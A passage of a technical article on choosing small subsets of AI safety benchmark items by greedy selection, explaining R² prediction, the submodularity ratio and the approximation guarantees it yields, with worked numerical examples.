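# Greedy selection of a small evaluation suite to predict a model's overall safety score, and what the submodularity ratio guarantees

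## The problem of predicting a safety score from a few test items

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model behaves unsafely on a fixed set of prompts. Testers send the model each prompt, a judge (often another language model) scores each response, and the average score becomes the model's aggregate safety score. An item is a prompt or question together with its scored response. Some items are multiple-choice questions, and others are red-team probes, which testers write to provoke unsafe behaviour. A benchmark is a published set of items, and a suite is a set of items or benchmarks that testers run together.

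Many items in a large suite measure nearly the same thing, so a small subset might predict the score on the full suite. Greedy selection is the simplest way to find such a subset. It starts with no items and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the prediction. Statisticians have used this procedure for decades, and there are theorems about how close it comes to the best possible subset.

### Why anyone would shrink a safety evaluation

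Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, estimate that a full pass over modern safety suites takes on the order of 100,000 responses. The six benchmarks they study contain 19,902 items in total, from 100 in SimpleSafetyTests to 11,435 in SafetyBench, so testing five models on every item takes about 100,000 responses. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) used 741,312 evaluations to test 26 small models on five suites, or 28,512 per model.

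The cost of testing depends on the items. Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 to run 29 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, or less than three hundredths of a cent per response. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests the capabilities of AI agents on long tasks, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. Safety tests in which an agent acts for many steps are similarly expensive. Unfortunately, the cheapest benchmarks are the ones that can be shortened most. According to the same article, model rankings survive a 100- to 200-fold cut in ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, but only a 2- to 3.5-fold cut in agent benchmarks.

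The cost also recurs, because developers run the same benchmarks many times before a release. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) points out that they do this to track training, compare designs and choose which checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) to ship. Safety tests are also repeated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes evaluating multiple snapshots throughout training before deciding a model's risk level. An extreme case is Pythia, a family of open models built for studying how training proceeds, which has 2,464 checkpoints. Hugging Face cites an estimate that evaluating checkpoints on this scale may cost more than the training did.

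Much of this spending yields little information. A prompt that every model refuses cannot distinguish one model from another. Near-duplicate prompts repeat information and also distort the score. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) notes that a crowded region of similar prompts weighs more in the aggregate. A subset chosen to predict the aggregate will reproduce that weighting, even if it was unintended.

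### The score matrix and R²

The input for choosing a subset is a score matrix, a table with one row per model already evaluated and one column per item. The matrix can come from public data. Spagliardi and colleagues, for example, used responses from 77 to 82 models on each of four benchmarks in HELM Safety, a leaderboard run at Stanford. The same mathematics applies when each column is a whole benchmark instead of a single item.

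*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) standardizes each column of the table by subtracting its mean over models and dividing by its standard deviation. Every column then has mean 0 and variance 1, and a score of +1 means one standard deviation safer than the average model on that item. An item on which all models score the same has no variance and drops out.

A linear prediction can now be computed from the correlation matrix C and the vector b. C has an entry for each pair of items, which is near 1 if the same models do well on both and near 0 if scores on the two items have no linear relation. b gives each item's correlation with the target, which might be the aggregate score on the full suite.

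Suppose a tester picks a set S of items and predicts the target Z by a weighted sum of the scores on them, Z′. The measure of success is R², the share of the target's variance across models that the prediction explains:

R² = (Var(Z) − E[(Z − Z′)²]) / Var(Z)

An R² of 1 means exact prediction for every model, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average each time. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, use the standard result that, with the best possible weights,

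R²(S) = b_S′ C_S⁻¹ b_S

Here b_S is the part of b that belongs to the chosen items, written as a row on the left (the prime marks the transpose) and as a column on the right, and C_S⁻¹ is the inverse of the correlation matrix among them. In words: start from how well each chosen item tracks the target, then correct for how much the chosen items overlap. With one item the formula reduces to the squared correlation b₁². With two items whose correlation with each other is c, it becomes

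R² = (b₁² + b₂² − 2c·b₁b₂) / (1 − c²)

If the two are uncorrelated, c is 0 and their separate contributions simply add up.

A high R² on the table is weak evidence of predictive accuracy when there are many items and few models. With 29 models, any 28 linearly independent items can fit any target exactly, even random numbers. Researchers therefore leave some models out when selecting items and use them only to test the predictions.

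### Aggregate, profile and ranking

"Predicting the safety evaluation" can mean several things, and a subset that is good for one may be poor for another.

The formula above has a single target, such as the aggregate score. That suits a developer who wants to know whether a new checkpoint is safer overall than the last one, but an aggregate score doesn't show where a model is unsafe. Two models with the same average could fail in quite different categories of harm. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark organised by such categories, overall scores range from 0.17 to 1.00. Many models score below 0.10 on automated decision-making and on advice in heavily regulated industries, while nearly all score above 0.75 on non-consensual nudity.

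A tester may want to predict a model's safety profile, meaning its separate scores on all the benchmarks or harm categories. With this many targets, a natural objective is the sum of their R² values, which Smola calls explained variance. An item that closely tracks the average score may be of little use here if it fails to track the categories that vary most.

Other researchers try to predict only the ranking of models. Spagliardi and colleagues judge a subset by Spearman's ρ, the correlation between models' rank positions on the subset and on the full benchmark. Ranking can be an easier goal, because a subset that puts every model ten points too high still ranks them perfectly. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) used a greedy search to choose 40 tasks that would reproduce the full scores. Over 25 rows of the leaderboard, the subset barely changed the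 order (ρ = 0.99), but its scores differed from the full scores by 2.5 points on average and by 11.1 in the worst case. Choosing the tasks carefully reduced the error in the scores but did little for the ranking, since almost any balanced subset of that size kept most of the order.

Ranking models can also be harder than predicting their scores. When many models score close together near the top, errors too small to matter for the score will change the order. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, so a tester could predict all 67 scores to within a few points and still have little idea which model was safest.

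A safety rule such as "do not release below 0.9" requires an estimate of the score itself, because a correct ranking of models doesn't show which of them reach 0.9. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measure score prediction and ranking separately on capability benchmarks, and neither result can be derived from the other. Five inexpensive benchmarks predicted the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 4.55 points. In a different test, 92.1% of pairwise rankings were preserved, with an allowance of five points.

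### Greedy selection by hand

An invented example with three items illustrates the procedure. Item 1 is a request for help breaking into a neighbour's house, item 2 is the same request in other words, and item 3 is a request for an abusive message to a colleague. The goal is to predict the aggregate score on a large suite.

| | Correlation with target | With item 1 | With item 2 | With item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
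| Item 1 (break-in) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Item 2 (break-in, reworded) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Item 3 (abusive message) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

In the first round, each item is evaluated alone, so its R² is its squared correlation with the target, which is 0.64 for item 1, 0.61 for item 2 and 0.25 for item 3. Greedy selection picks item 1.

In the second round, the two-item formula gives an R² of 0.644 for items 1 and 2, only 0.004 more than item 1 alone. Items 1 and 3 reach 0.760, a gain of 0.12, so greedy selection takes item 3, even though it was by far the weakest predictor on its own. A tester who took the two items with the highest correlations would have chosen the two break-in prompts, with an R² of 0.644.

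Adding item 2 last brings the total to 0.763. Item 2 adds 0.61 when picked first, 0.004 when picked after its near-duplicate, and 0.003 when picked after both of the others. This pattern is called diminishing returns. An objective is submodular when the pattern always holds, meaning that an item never adds more to a larger selection than to a smaller one contained in it. Smola gives a similar example with exam subjects, in which the second of two near-duplicate chemistry tests adds little once the first is selected.

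Diminishing returns make it reasonable to choose one item at a time. If items can only lose value as the selection grows, an item that looks useless now will not become essential later.

R² does not always behave like this. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) constructs three variables for which greedy selection fails almost completely. In one version of that example, the first variable has a correlation of 0 with the target, the second 0.1 and the third 0.2. Greedy selection takes the third, then the second, and ends with an R² of about 0.05. The best pair is the first and the second, with an R² of exactly 1. The second variable is almost a copy of the first (their correlation is 0.995) plus a small multiple of the target, so a regression on both can subtract out the first and scale up what remains to recover the target. Greedy selection misses this pair because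 it looks only one step ahead, and the first variable has no predictive value alone.

### Why not try every subset

An exhaustive search would avoid that mistake and is possible for small problems. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 57 subjects, which have 4,187,106 subsets of five. A computer can run that many regressions, though repeating the search for larger subsets and different samples of models soon becomes impractical. Searching over individual items is infeasible even for a small safety benchmark. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, which have about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ subsets of ten. At a million subsets per second, the search would take about 800,000 years.

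Greedy selection computes R² for 275 candidate sets in the MMLU case and 3,955 in the HarmBench case. An exact method is unlikely to be comparably fast in general because, as Das and Kempe note, the problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size.

### Where the method comes from

Statisticians call this task subset selection for regression, and they call the greedy procedure for it forward regression. Das and Kempe wrote in 2011 that every commercial statistics package included greedy algorithms of this kind.

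Engineers met the same problem when placing sensors. A building or a lake has room for many thermometers, but neighbouring ones give nearly the same reading, so engineers have to choose where to put the few they can install. In *Sensor Selection for Minimizing Worst-Case Prediction Error*, Das and Kempe (2008) asked which k of n sensors to read in order to predict an aggregate over all of them. Here, the test items are the sensors, their safety scores are the readings, and the overall safety score is the aggregate. *Submodularity in Action* (2020), a signal processing tutorial, points out that R² also has the same functional form as the signal-to-noise ratio that engineers maximise when they select sensors to detect a signal in Gaussian noise.

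Earlier work did not explain why greedy selection works as well as it does. Most of the known bounds held only when all the variables were nearly uncorrelated, so they were of no use for test items that probe related behaviour. The 2011 paper replaced that condition with a number, the submodularity ratio, which measures how far an objective departs from diminishing returns, and proved a guarantee that weakens gradually as the ratio falls. Das and Kempe (2018), in *Approximate Submodularity and its Applications*, also treat the reverse problem, in which the tester sets a target value and wants the fewest items that reach it.

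A guarantee of this type compares the greedy set with the best set of the same size. If no ten items predict a safety score well, proving that greedy selection comes close to the best ten is of little use. The guarantee also applies to C and b as estimated from models already tested, and Smola says explicitly that it does not bound the accuracy of predictions. We therefore need to find out when the correlations between safety items give a small greedy suite a useful guarantee, and how much of what a tester wants to know about the next model that guarantee covers.

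## What is proved about greedy selection

In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that greedy selection comes within a fixed factor of the best set whenever returns diminish. Their theorem makes three assumptions about the objective f, the function that gives each set of items its value. The empty set has value 0, adding an item never lowers the value (f is monotone), and f is submodular. The k items that greedy selection picks then have at least

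1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

times the value of the best k items. The factor is the same for every pool of items and every submodular objective. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger factor in general, as Uriel Feige proved in 1998 (on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP).

R² satisfies the first two assumptions. It is zero when no items are selected, and adding an item can't lower it on the table because the regression can give that item a weight of zero. But R² violates the third assumption, submodularity, so the theorem doesn't apply. Das and Kempe's result covers objectives that violate this assumption to a known degree.

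### The submodularity ratio

Suppose a tester has already chosen a set L and is considering a further group of items S. The tester can add each item of S to L on its own, note the gain, and sum these separate gains. Alternatively, the tester can add the whole group at once and note the joint gain. The ratio of the two is

γ(L, S) = Σ_{x in S} [f(L ∪ {x}) − f(L)] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)]

Under diminishing returns, the separate gains sum to at least the joint gain, so the ratio is 1 or more. A ratio below 1 means that the joint gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains. Das and Kempe define the submodularity ratio γ as the smallest value of this ratio over all subsets L of the greedy selection and all groups S of at most k other items. γ can't exceed 1, because a group with a single item has a ratio of 1.

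γ is 1 in the three-item example with the two break-in prompts. It is at most 0.01 in the earlier example where greedy selection fails, because the two best variables have R² values of 0 and 0.01 separately and 1 jointly.

### The proof

Das and Kempe proved that the R² of the k greedily chosen items is at least 1 − e^(−γ) times the best R² that any k items can reach. OPT denotes that best value, S* a set that attains it, and G_i the greedy set after i picks. The proof tracks the gap OPT − R²(G_i).

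Imagine adding to G_i all the items of S* that it lacks. The enlarged set contains S*, so its R² is at least OPT, and the joint gain is at least as large as the gap. By the definition of γ, the separate gains of the missing items sum to at least γ times the joint gain, and hence to at least γ times the gap. At most k items are missing, so one of them must have a separate gain of at least γ/k times the gap. Greedy selection takes the item with the largest gain of all, so

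R²(G_{i+1}) − R²(G_i) ≥ (γ/k) · (OPT − R²(G_i))

Each pick therefore closes at least a share γ/k of the remaining gap and leaves at most a share 1 − γ/k. The gap is OPT at the start, when no items are selected. After k picks it is at most (1 − γ/k)^k · OPT, which gives

R²(G_k) ≥ [1 − (1 − γ/k)^k] · OPT ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · OPT

The last step uses the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). With k = 5 and γ = 0.7, for example, each pick closes at least 14% of the remaining gap to the optimum, so five picks reach at least 53% of the optimum. The exponential bound, which holds for every k, gives 50%. Setting γ = 1 recovers the 1978 theorem.

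A tester can also select more than k items. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* shows that r greedy picks achieve an R² at least 1 − e^(−γr/k) times the best possible with k items. The table gives both versions of the guarantee.

| γ | k greedy items, as a share of the best k | 2k greedy items, as a share of the best k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
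| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The last column requires γ for the larger greedy set. This γ can be lower than the one for k items because the minimum is over more sets L.

### How strong a 63% guarantee is

These theorems prove less than the term "near-optimal" suggests, though researchers often cite them when applying it to greedy selection. Suppose the best ten items explain 90% of the variance in the aggregate safety score. Even with γ = 1, the theorem guarantees only that ten greedily chosen items explain at least 57%. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 3.2 points for the best ten items and could be as high as 6.6 points for the greedy ten. Always guessing the average score would give an error of 10 points.

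Strengthening the guarantee takes many extra items. With γ = 0.7, greedy selection needs 43 items to guarantee 95% of the best ten-item R², provided γ stays at 0.7 for the larger set.

Greedy selection usually does much better than the worst case. *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* (Balkanski, Qian and Singer, 2021) computes upper bounds on the optimum for submodular objectives on a variety of real datasets, and finds that the greedy set often has at least 95% of the best possible value.

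A better proof could not raise the guarantee for objectives in general. Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, constructed objectives on which greedy selection does exactly as badly as the theory allows. Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity*, showed that no algorithm, greedy or otherwise, that evaluates the objective on a polynomial number of sets can guarantee more than 1 − e^(−γ) for every monotone objective with ratio γ.

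Both results concern arbitrary set functions, and R² is a rather special one. An algorithm for choosing test items can read the correlations C and b directly, whereas Harshaw and colleagues consider only algorithms that query the value of one set at a time. Their result therefore does not rule out a stronger guarantee specific to R².

### The smallest sparse eigenvalue

Computing γ from its definition requires checking an enormous number of pairs of sets. Das and Kempe therefore prove a lower bound on γ that depends only on the correlations between items and not on the target.

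The bound uses eigenvalues. For a group of items with standardized scores, the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is the smallest variance that a weighted sum of the scores can have when the squared weights add up to 1. Two items with a correlation of 0.95 have a smallest eigenvalue of 0.05, which the weights 0.71 and −0.71 attain: the two scores nearly cancel. The value is near zero whenever one item is almost a linear combination of others. Let λ(2k) be the smallest such eigenvalue over all groups of 2k items. Das and Kempe call this the smallest 2k-sparse eigenvalue and show that

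γ ≥ λ(2k)

In the simplest case, L is empty. The joint gain of a group S is then its R², b_S′ C_S⁻¹ b_S, and the separate gains are the squared correlations with the target, which sum to b_S′ b_S. The joint gain divided by this sum is at most the largest eigenvalue of C_S⁻¹, which is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of C_S. γ(∅, S) is the reciprocal of that ratio, so it is at least the smallest eigenvalue of C_S.

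If L isn't empty, the same argument applies to the residuals of the items in S, meaning the parts of their scores that L can't predict, rescaled to variance 1. Their smallest eigenvalue is at least the smallest eigenvalue for the original items in L and S together. This is because any weighted sum of the rescaled residuals whose squared weights add up to 1 is also a weighted sum of the original items in L and S. The residuals had variances of at most 1 before rescaling, so rescaling can't have shrunk the weights on S, and the items in L add weights of their own. The squared weights on the original items therefore add up to at least 1, so the variance of the sum is at least the smallest eigenvalue for L and S together. The 2k comes from L and S having at most k items each.

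This bound can be far too pessimistic. In the break-in example the smallest eigenvalue is 0.05, so the eigenvalue bound guarantees 5% of the optimum, while the true γ of 1 guarantees 63%. The small eigenvalue comes from the difference between the scores on the two near-identical prompts, and the target hardly depends on that difference. Das and Kempe point out that γ can be much larger than the smallest eigenvalue unless the target lines up with a direction that has a small eigenvalue.

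The eigenvalue is also NP-hard to compute exactly, and it is uninformative when there are few models. For example, a table of 29 models has at most 28 linearly independent columns, so λ(2k) is zero for any suite of 15 or more items.

Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix (a ridge term) keeps the bound above zero, but the objective becomes a penalised fit instead of R². *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) does this to choose training examples for language models. In a check against every possible subset, greedy selection reached 99.99% of the optimum on average, while the worst-case bound was 0.07.

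### Faster procedures with weaker guarantees

Greedy selection fits a new regression for every candidate at every step. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method in signal processing, fits only one regression per step and then adds the item whose scores correlate most strongly with the remaining prediction errors. Greedy selection picks the item with the largest gain in R², which is the item's squared covariance with the remaining errors, divided by the variance of the part of its scores that the chosen items can't predict. Matching pursuit skips this division, so it undervalues an item that mostly repeats the chosen ones when the small part they can't predict is a good predictor of the target.

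Das and Kempe proved that matching pursuit reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ·λ(2k)) of the optimum, and *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* improved this to 1 − e^(−λ(2k)). With γ = 0.7 and λ(2k) = 0.1, the guarantee rises from 7% to 10% of the optimum, compared with 50% for greedy selection.

The simplest procedure ranks items by their individual correlations with the target and takes the top k. Das and Kempe prove that this achieves at least a fraction of the best R² equal to γ, computed for an empty L, divided by the largest eigenvalue of any k-item correlation matrix. That eigenvalue grows with redundancy among the items. If ten items all correlate at 0.5 with each other, it is 5.5, so the guarantee is only 18% even when γ = 1. In the break-in example, this procedure reaches 85% of the best R².

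Random sampling saves computation with a smaller loss in the guarantee. Khanna, Elenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Greedy Feature Selection via Weak Submodularity*, analysed a version of greedy selection that considers only a random sample of candidates at each step. With samples of (n/k)·ln(1/δ) items from a pool of n, the expected value is at least 1 − e^(−γ) − δ of the optimum. For the 11,435 items of SafetyBench, with k = 50 and δ = 0.05, each step considers 686 candidates. The run evaluates about 34,000 sets instead of 571,000, and the guarantee drops by five percentage points.

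### From one score to a safety profile

The proof of the main theorem needs an objective that is monotone, equals 0 on the empty set and has a submodularity ratio of γ. Because the proof doesn't use the formula for R², Smola is able to extend the guarantee from one target to many.

Suppose a suite has N benchmarks and a tester wants to run only a subset A and predict the rest. Let R²(j | A) be the share of the variance of benchmark j, across models, that the best linear prediction from A explains. Explained variance is the sum

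F(A) = Σ_{j=1}^{N} R²(j | A)

in which each selected benchmark counts as 1, since it predicts itself perfectly. With harm categories in place of benchmarks, F measures how well the selected categories predict the whole safety profile.

Each target j has its own submodularity ratio γ_j, and the ratio for the sum of the targets is at least the smallest of these, γ_min. For any fixed L and S, each target's separate gains sum to at least γ_j times its joint gain, and so to at least γ_min times its joint gain. Adding these inequalities over the targets gives the same bound for the sum. The ratio for the sum is often higher than γ_min, because each target counts in proportion to its joint gain.

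A guarantee on F is weaker for the benchmarks that the tester wants to predict, because F also includes the k benchmarks that the tester runs, each with an R² of 1. The average R² over the other benchmarks is (F − k)/(N − k). Suppose there are 20 benchmarks and the best five give F = 17, which means an average R² of 0.80 on the other fifteen. A 63% guarantee ensures only that F is at least 10.7, which means an average R² of at least 0.38 on the unselected benchmarks, or 48% of the best possible average.

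Facility location is an alternative objective that is submodular whatever the data. It scores each benchmark by its single best stand-in among those selected, for example by the highest squared correlation. A new stand-in helps only where it beats the current best, which can only improve as the selection grows, so gains never increase. Greedy selection therefore reaches at least 63% of the best facility location value, and this guarantee doesn't require calculating γ. With squared correlations, facility location is also a lower bound on explained variance, because a regression on several benchmarks explains at least as much as the best one alone. However, the 63% guarantee applies only to the facility location value, and explained variance can be much higher for a set of benchmarks that predict well only in combination.

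### A bound computed after the run

The guarantees so far apply before anyone runs the selection. An inequality from the middle of the proof gives a bound that uses the results of the run and is often much tighter. For any chosen set L, the gap to the optimum is at most the joint gain of the missing items of S*, which is at most 1/γ times the sum of their separate gains. The tester doesn't know which items belong to S*, but no k items can have separate gains that sum to more than the k largest available. Therefore

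OPT ≤ R²(L) + (1/γ) · (sum of the k largest separate gains that remain)

In the break-in example, the greedy pair has an R² of 0.760, the only remaining gain is 0.003, and γ is 1. Therefore, no pair of items can exceed 0.763, and the greedy pair has at least 99.6% of the best pair's R².

For a larger example, suppose that ten greedy items reach an R² of 0.60 and the ten largest remaining gains are 0.01 each. If γ = 0.7, the best ten items can reach an R² of at most 0.60 + 0.10/0.7 = 0.74, so the greedy set achieves at least 81% of the optimum, compared with the 50% guaranteed in advance. If γ = 0.2, the upper limit is 1.10, which is useless because R² can't exceed 1.

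Because R² cannot exceed 1, a greedy set with an R² of 0.60 achieves at least 60% of the optimal R², whatever the correlations are. The advance guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) therefore adds information only when the greedy R² is below that value, which is at most about 0.63. If a small suite predicts the safety score well on the table, no theorem is needed to show that it is close to the best suite of its size. The theory matters most for a suite with a mediocre R², where the tester wants to know whether a better choice of items would help.

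The bound computed after the run still requires γ, or a lower limit on it, which the run doesn't provide. This isn't a problem for submodular objectives such as facility location, because their γ is 1. For such objectives, *Data-dependent Evaluations for Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (Zhang, Tang and Tang, 2026) derives upper bounds on the optimum when items have different costs and the tester has a fixed budget.

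### Curvature and local ratios

Bian and colleagues strengthen the guarantee with a second number, the curvature α, which measures how far an item's gain can shrink as the selection grows. It is the smallest α such that every item always keeps at least a share 1 − α of its earlier gain. If gains never shrink, α is 0, and if some item can become worthless, α is 1. Greedy selection then reaches at least

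(1/α) · (1 − e^(−αγ))

of the optimum. With α = 1 this is Das and Kempe's guarantee, and as α approaches 0 it rises to γ. For γ = 0.7 and α = 0.5 the guarantee is 59% instead of 50%.

Redundant test items have a curvature close to 1, so this refinement helps least with the suites that testers have most reason to shrink. In the break-in example, item 2 loses more than 99% of its gain once the other two items are selected. Bian and colleagues also define a milder version of curvature based only on the items that greedy selection picks. In the example, this version gives α = 0.95, which raises the guarantee from 0.632 to 0.645.

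A more useful refinement is to restrict γ to the sets that greedy selection passes through (G_0, G_1 and so on), because the proof compares separate and joint gains only at those sets, not at every subset of the final selection. Bian and colleagues call the smallest ratio over these sets the greedy submodularity ratio, and it is never lower than γ. *Weakly Submodular Function Maximization Using Local Submodularity Ratio* (2020) develops guarantees from a separate ratio at each step.

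If the proof uses a separate ratio γ_i for each pick, the guarantee becomes 1 − (1 − γ_1/k)(1 − γ_2/k)…(1 − γ_k/k). For example, if k = 5 and the ratio is 0.3 at the first pick but 0.9 at the other four, the guarantee is 57.5%, while using a single γ of 0.3 would give 27%. A group of items that are useful only in combination therefore lowers the guarantee less if it affects just one pick.

### Yes-or-no targets

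Some safety outcomes are pass or fail rather than scores, such as the result of a later red-team exercise. To predict such an outcome, a tester would use logistic regression, which predicts a probability. The natural objective is then the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the observed outcomes are under the fitted model.

*Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* extends the theory to this case and to many other statistical models. Let D be the sum of the squared slopes of the log-likelihood with respect to the new items' weights, measured while those weights are still zero. Let M and m be the greatest and least curvature of the log-likelihood over weight vectors with few non-zero entries. The new items' separate gains then sum to at least D/(2M), and their joint gain is at most D/(2m), so γ is at least m/M. For linear regression with standardized scores, M can be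 set to 1 and m is the smallest sparse eigenvalue, so the earlier bound is a special case.

For logistic regression, the bound can be weak even when the items aren't redundant. The curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of passing. This product falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.05 at p = 0.95, so m can be very small if nearly all models pass.

### Quotas and unequal costs

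All the guarantees for R² above assume that only the number of items is restricted. A tester who wants to cover every harm category may prefer a quota, such as exactly one item from each category. Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey also proved in 1978 that greedy selection under such a quota reaches at least half of the optimum when the objective is submodular.

The guarantee does not hold for every objective. *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (Feldman and Ward, 2026) shows that for any γ below 1, there are objectives for which greedy selection under a quota achieves a share of the optimum that approaches zero as the pool grows. In the paper's construction, one category contains two items. The first is worth twice as much as the second when chosen alone, but the second makes all the remaining items far more valuable. Greedy selection takes the first, and the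 quota then rules out the second. With only a limit on size, greedy selection could still add the second later.

*When Weak Submodularity Meets Matroids* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed γ below 1, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, where r is the number of items that the quota allows. A randomised version of greedy selection has a guarantee that doesn't shrink with r, but its expected share of the optimal value is (1 + 1/γ)^(−2), which is only 17% for γ = 0.7. These worst cases are artificial objectives, and R² on real safety items may behave better. A tester who cares about coverage can still keep the guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) by putting the harm categories into the objective as targets of explained variance and limiting only the number of items.

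Unequal costs weaken the guarantees too, because an expensive early pick can use up most of the budget. The usual remedy is to build a set by repeatedly adding the item with the largest gain per unit of cost, then choose the better of that set and the best single affordable item. According to Smola, this choice reaches at least half of 1 − 1/e, or about 32%, of the best facility location value possible within the budget. For explained variance, the same procedure has no proven approximation factor.

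## Which correlations between items weaken the guarantee

Redundancy alone does not weaken the guarantee. If a tester adds an exact copy of an item to the pool, the two have a correlation of 1, so the smallest eigenvalue drops to 0 and the eigenvalue bound on γ becomes useless. But γ itself doesn't change. A group containing both has the same joint gain as it would without the copy, while the sum of separate gains counts the item twice, so that group's ratio can only rise.

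Whether γ falls depends on how the items correlate with the target as well as with each other.

### Two correlated items

Suppose two items have a correlation r with each other and correlations b₁ and b₂ with the target. Before the tester has selected anything, their separate gains sum to b₁² + b₂², and their joint gain is the two-item R². Dividing one by the other gives

ratio = (b₁² + b₂²)(1 − r²) / (b₁² + b₂² − 2r·b₁b₂)

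The table shows three cases with r = 0.9 and b₁ = 0.2. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.1 in all of them.

| Second item | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally predictive (b₂ = b₁) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1 + r = 1.9 |
| Uncorrelated with the target (b₂ = 0) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 1 − r² = 0.19 |
| Opposite correlation (b₂ = −b₁) | 0.08 | 0.80 | 1 − r = 0.1 |

Equally predictive items are near-duplicates, so either one predicts the target almost as well as both together. When b₂ = 0, item 2 is a suppressor: it predicts the target poorly alone but greatly improves the prediction when combined with item 1. Most of the variance in item 1 is irrelevant to the target, and item 2 measures that irrelevant part, so the regression can subtract it. When b₂ = −b₁, the irrelevant part dominates both items, and the target depends on the difference between the two items.

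The ratio is at least 1 if the items are uncorrelated, or if r·b₁b₂ is positive and |r| is at most 2|b₁b₂|/(b₁² + b₂²). Johnson, Stine and Foster (2016), in *Submodularity in Statistics*, explain the sign condition: items that correlate positively with each other should correlate with the target in the same direction, and items that correlate negatively with each other should correlate with it in opposite directions. A negative correlation does not by itself weaken the guarantee, because reverse-scoring the second item flips the signs of both r and b₂ and leaves the ratio unchanged.

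The limit on |r| means that strongly correlated items must have similar correlations with the target. At r = 0.9, the weaker correlation must be at least 63% of the stronger one. If the two are 0.6 and 0.3, the items explain 36% and 9% of the target's variance separately but 66% together, so the ratio is 0.68.

The ratio varies so much for the same r because it depends on how b lines up with the eigenvectors of the group's correlation matrix. Before any selection, the ratio for a group of any size is the harmonic mean of the matrix's eigenvalues, each weighted by the share of b's squared length along its eigenvector. For two items with r = 0.9, the eigenvectors are the sum of the scores, with eigenvalue 1.9, and their difference, with eigenvalue 0.1. If the items are equally predictive, all the weight is on the sum and the ratio is 1.9. Small values affect a harmonic mean the most, so a weight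 of just 5% on the difference lowers the ratio to 1.

The damage is also limited, because the joint gain can't exceed the variance that remains unexplained. If two items each have a correlation of 0.6 with the target, their separate gains sum to 0.72 and their joint gain is at most 1, so the ratio is at least 0.72 whatever r is. Severe suppression therefore requires items that predict weakly on their own. But γ is a minimum over groups from the whole pool, so a few weak items can determine it.

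The same reasoning applies after some items have been chosen. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) states that R² is submodular exactly when no item is a suppressor for another, given any set of items already selected. It calls this condition "rather strong".

### One common factor

A simple model of safety scores satisfies the condition. Suppose each item's standardized score is

Xᵢ = aᵢF + eᵢ

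where F is a model's general tendency to behave safely, with variance 1, and the errors eᵢ are independent of F and of each other. The loading aᵢ is then the item's correlation with F, and two items correlate at aᵢaⱼ. The correlation matrix is aa′ plus a diagonal matrix of the error variances 1 − aᵢ². Substituting it into Das and Kempe's formula b′C⁻¹b gives the R² with which a set of items predicts F:

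R² = s / (1 + s), where s = Σ aᵢ² / (1 − aᵢ²)

Each item adds its own signal-to-noise ratio to s, whatever the other items are. The best k items are therefore the k with the largest absolute loadings, and greedy selection picks those even if all the items correlate at 0.8 or more. Returns diminish because s/(1 + s) flattens as s grows. One item with a loading of 0.5 explains 25% of the variance in F, ten such items explain 77%, and thirty explain 91%.

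A tester usually wants to predict the total or average score on the suite, which also contains the items' errors. R² for this target is still submodular if every loading is positive. Let A be the sum of the unselected items' loadings and E the sum of their error variances. The selected items leave A²/(1 + s) + E of the total score's variance unexplained. Each pick removes the item's own error variance from E, lowers A and raises s. Lowering A and raising s both reduce how much the next pick can remove from A²/(1 + s), so γ is 1 and the 63% guarantee applies.

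### A second factor

The result no longer holds when items share something besides F. Suppose the target is caution, and item 1 asks for instructions to make a dangerous chemical. A model may get a safe score because it is cautious or because it doesn't know the chemistry. Let the score be 0.6 × caution − 0.7 × knowledge + error, where caution and knowledge are independent. Item 2 is a harmless chemistry question, scored as 0.9 × knowledge + error.

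Item 2 has no correlation with caution, but it helps to distinguish models that won't answer item 1 from those that can't. Item 1 alone explains 36% of the variance in caution, and the two items together explain 60%, so the ratio for the pair is 0.36/0.60 = 0.60.

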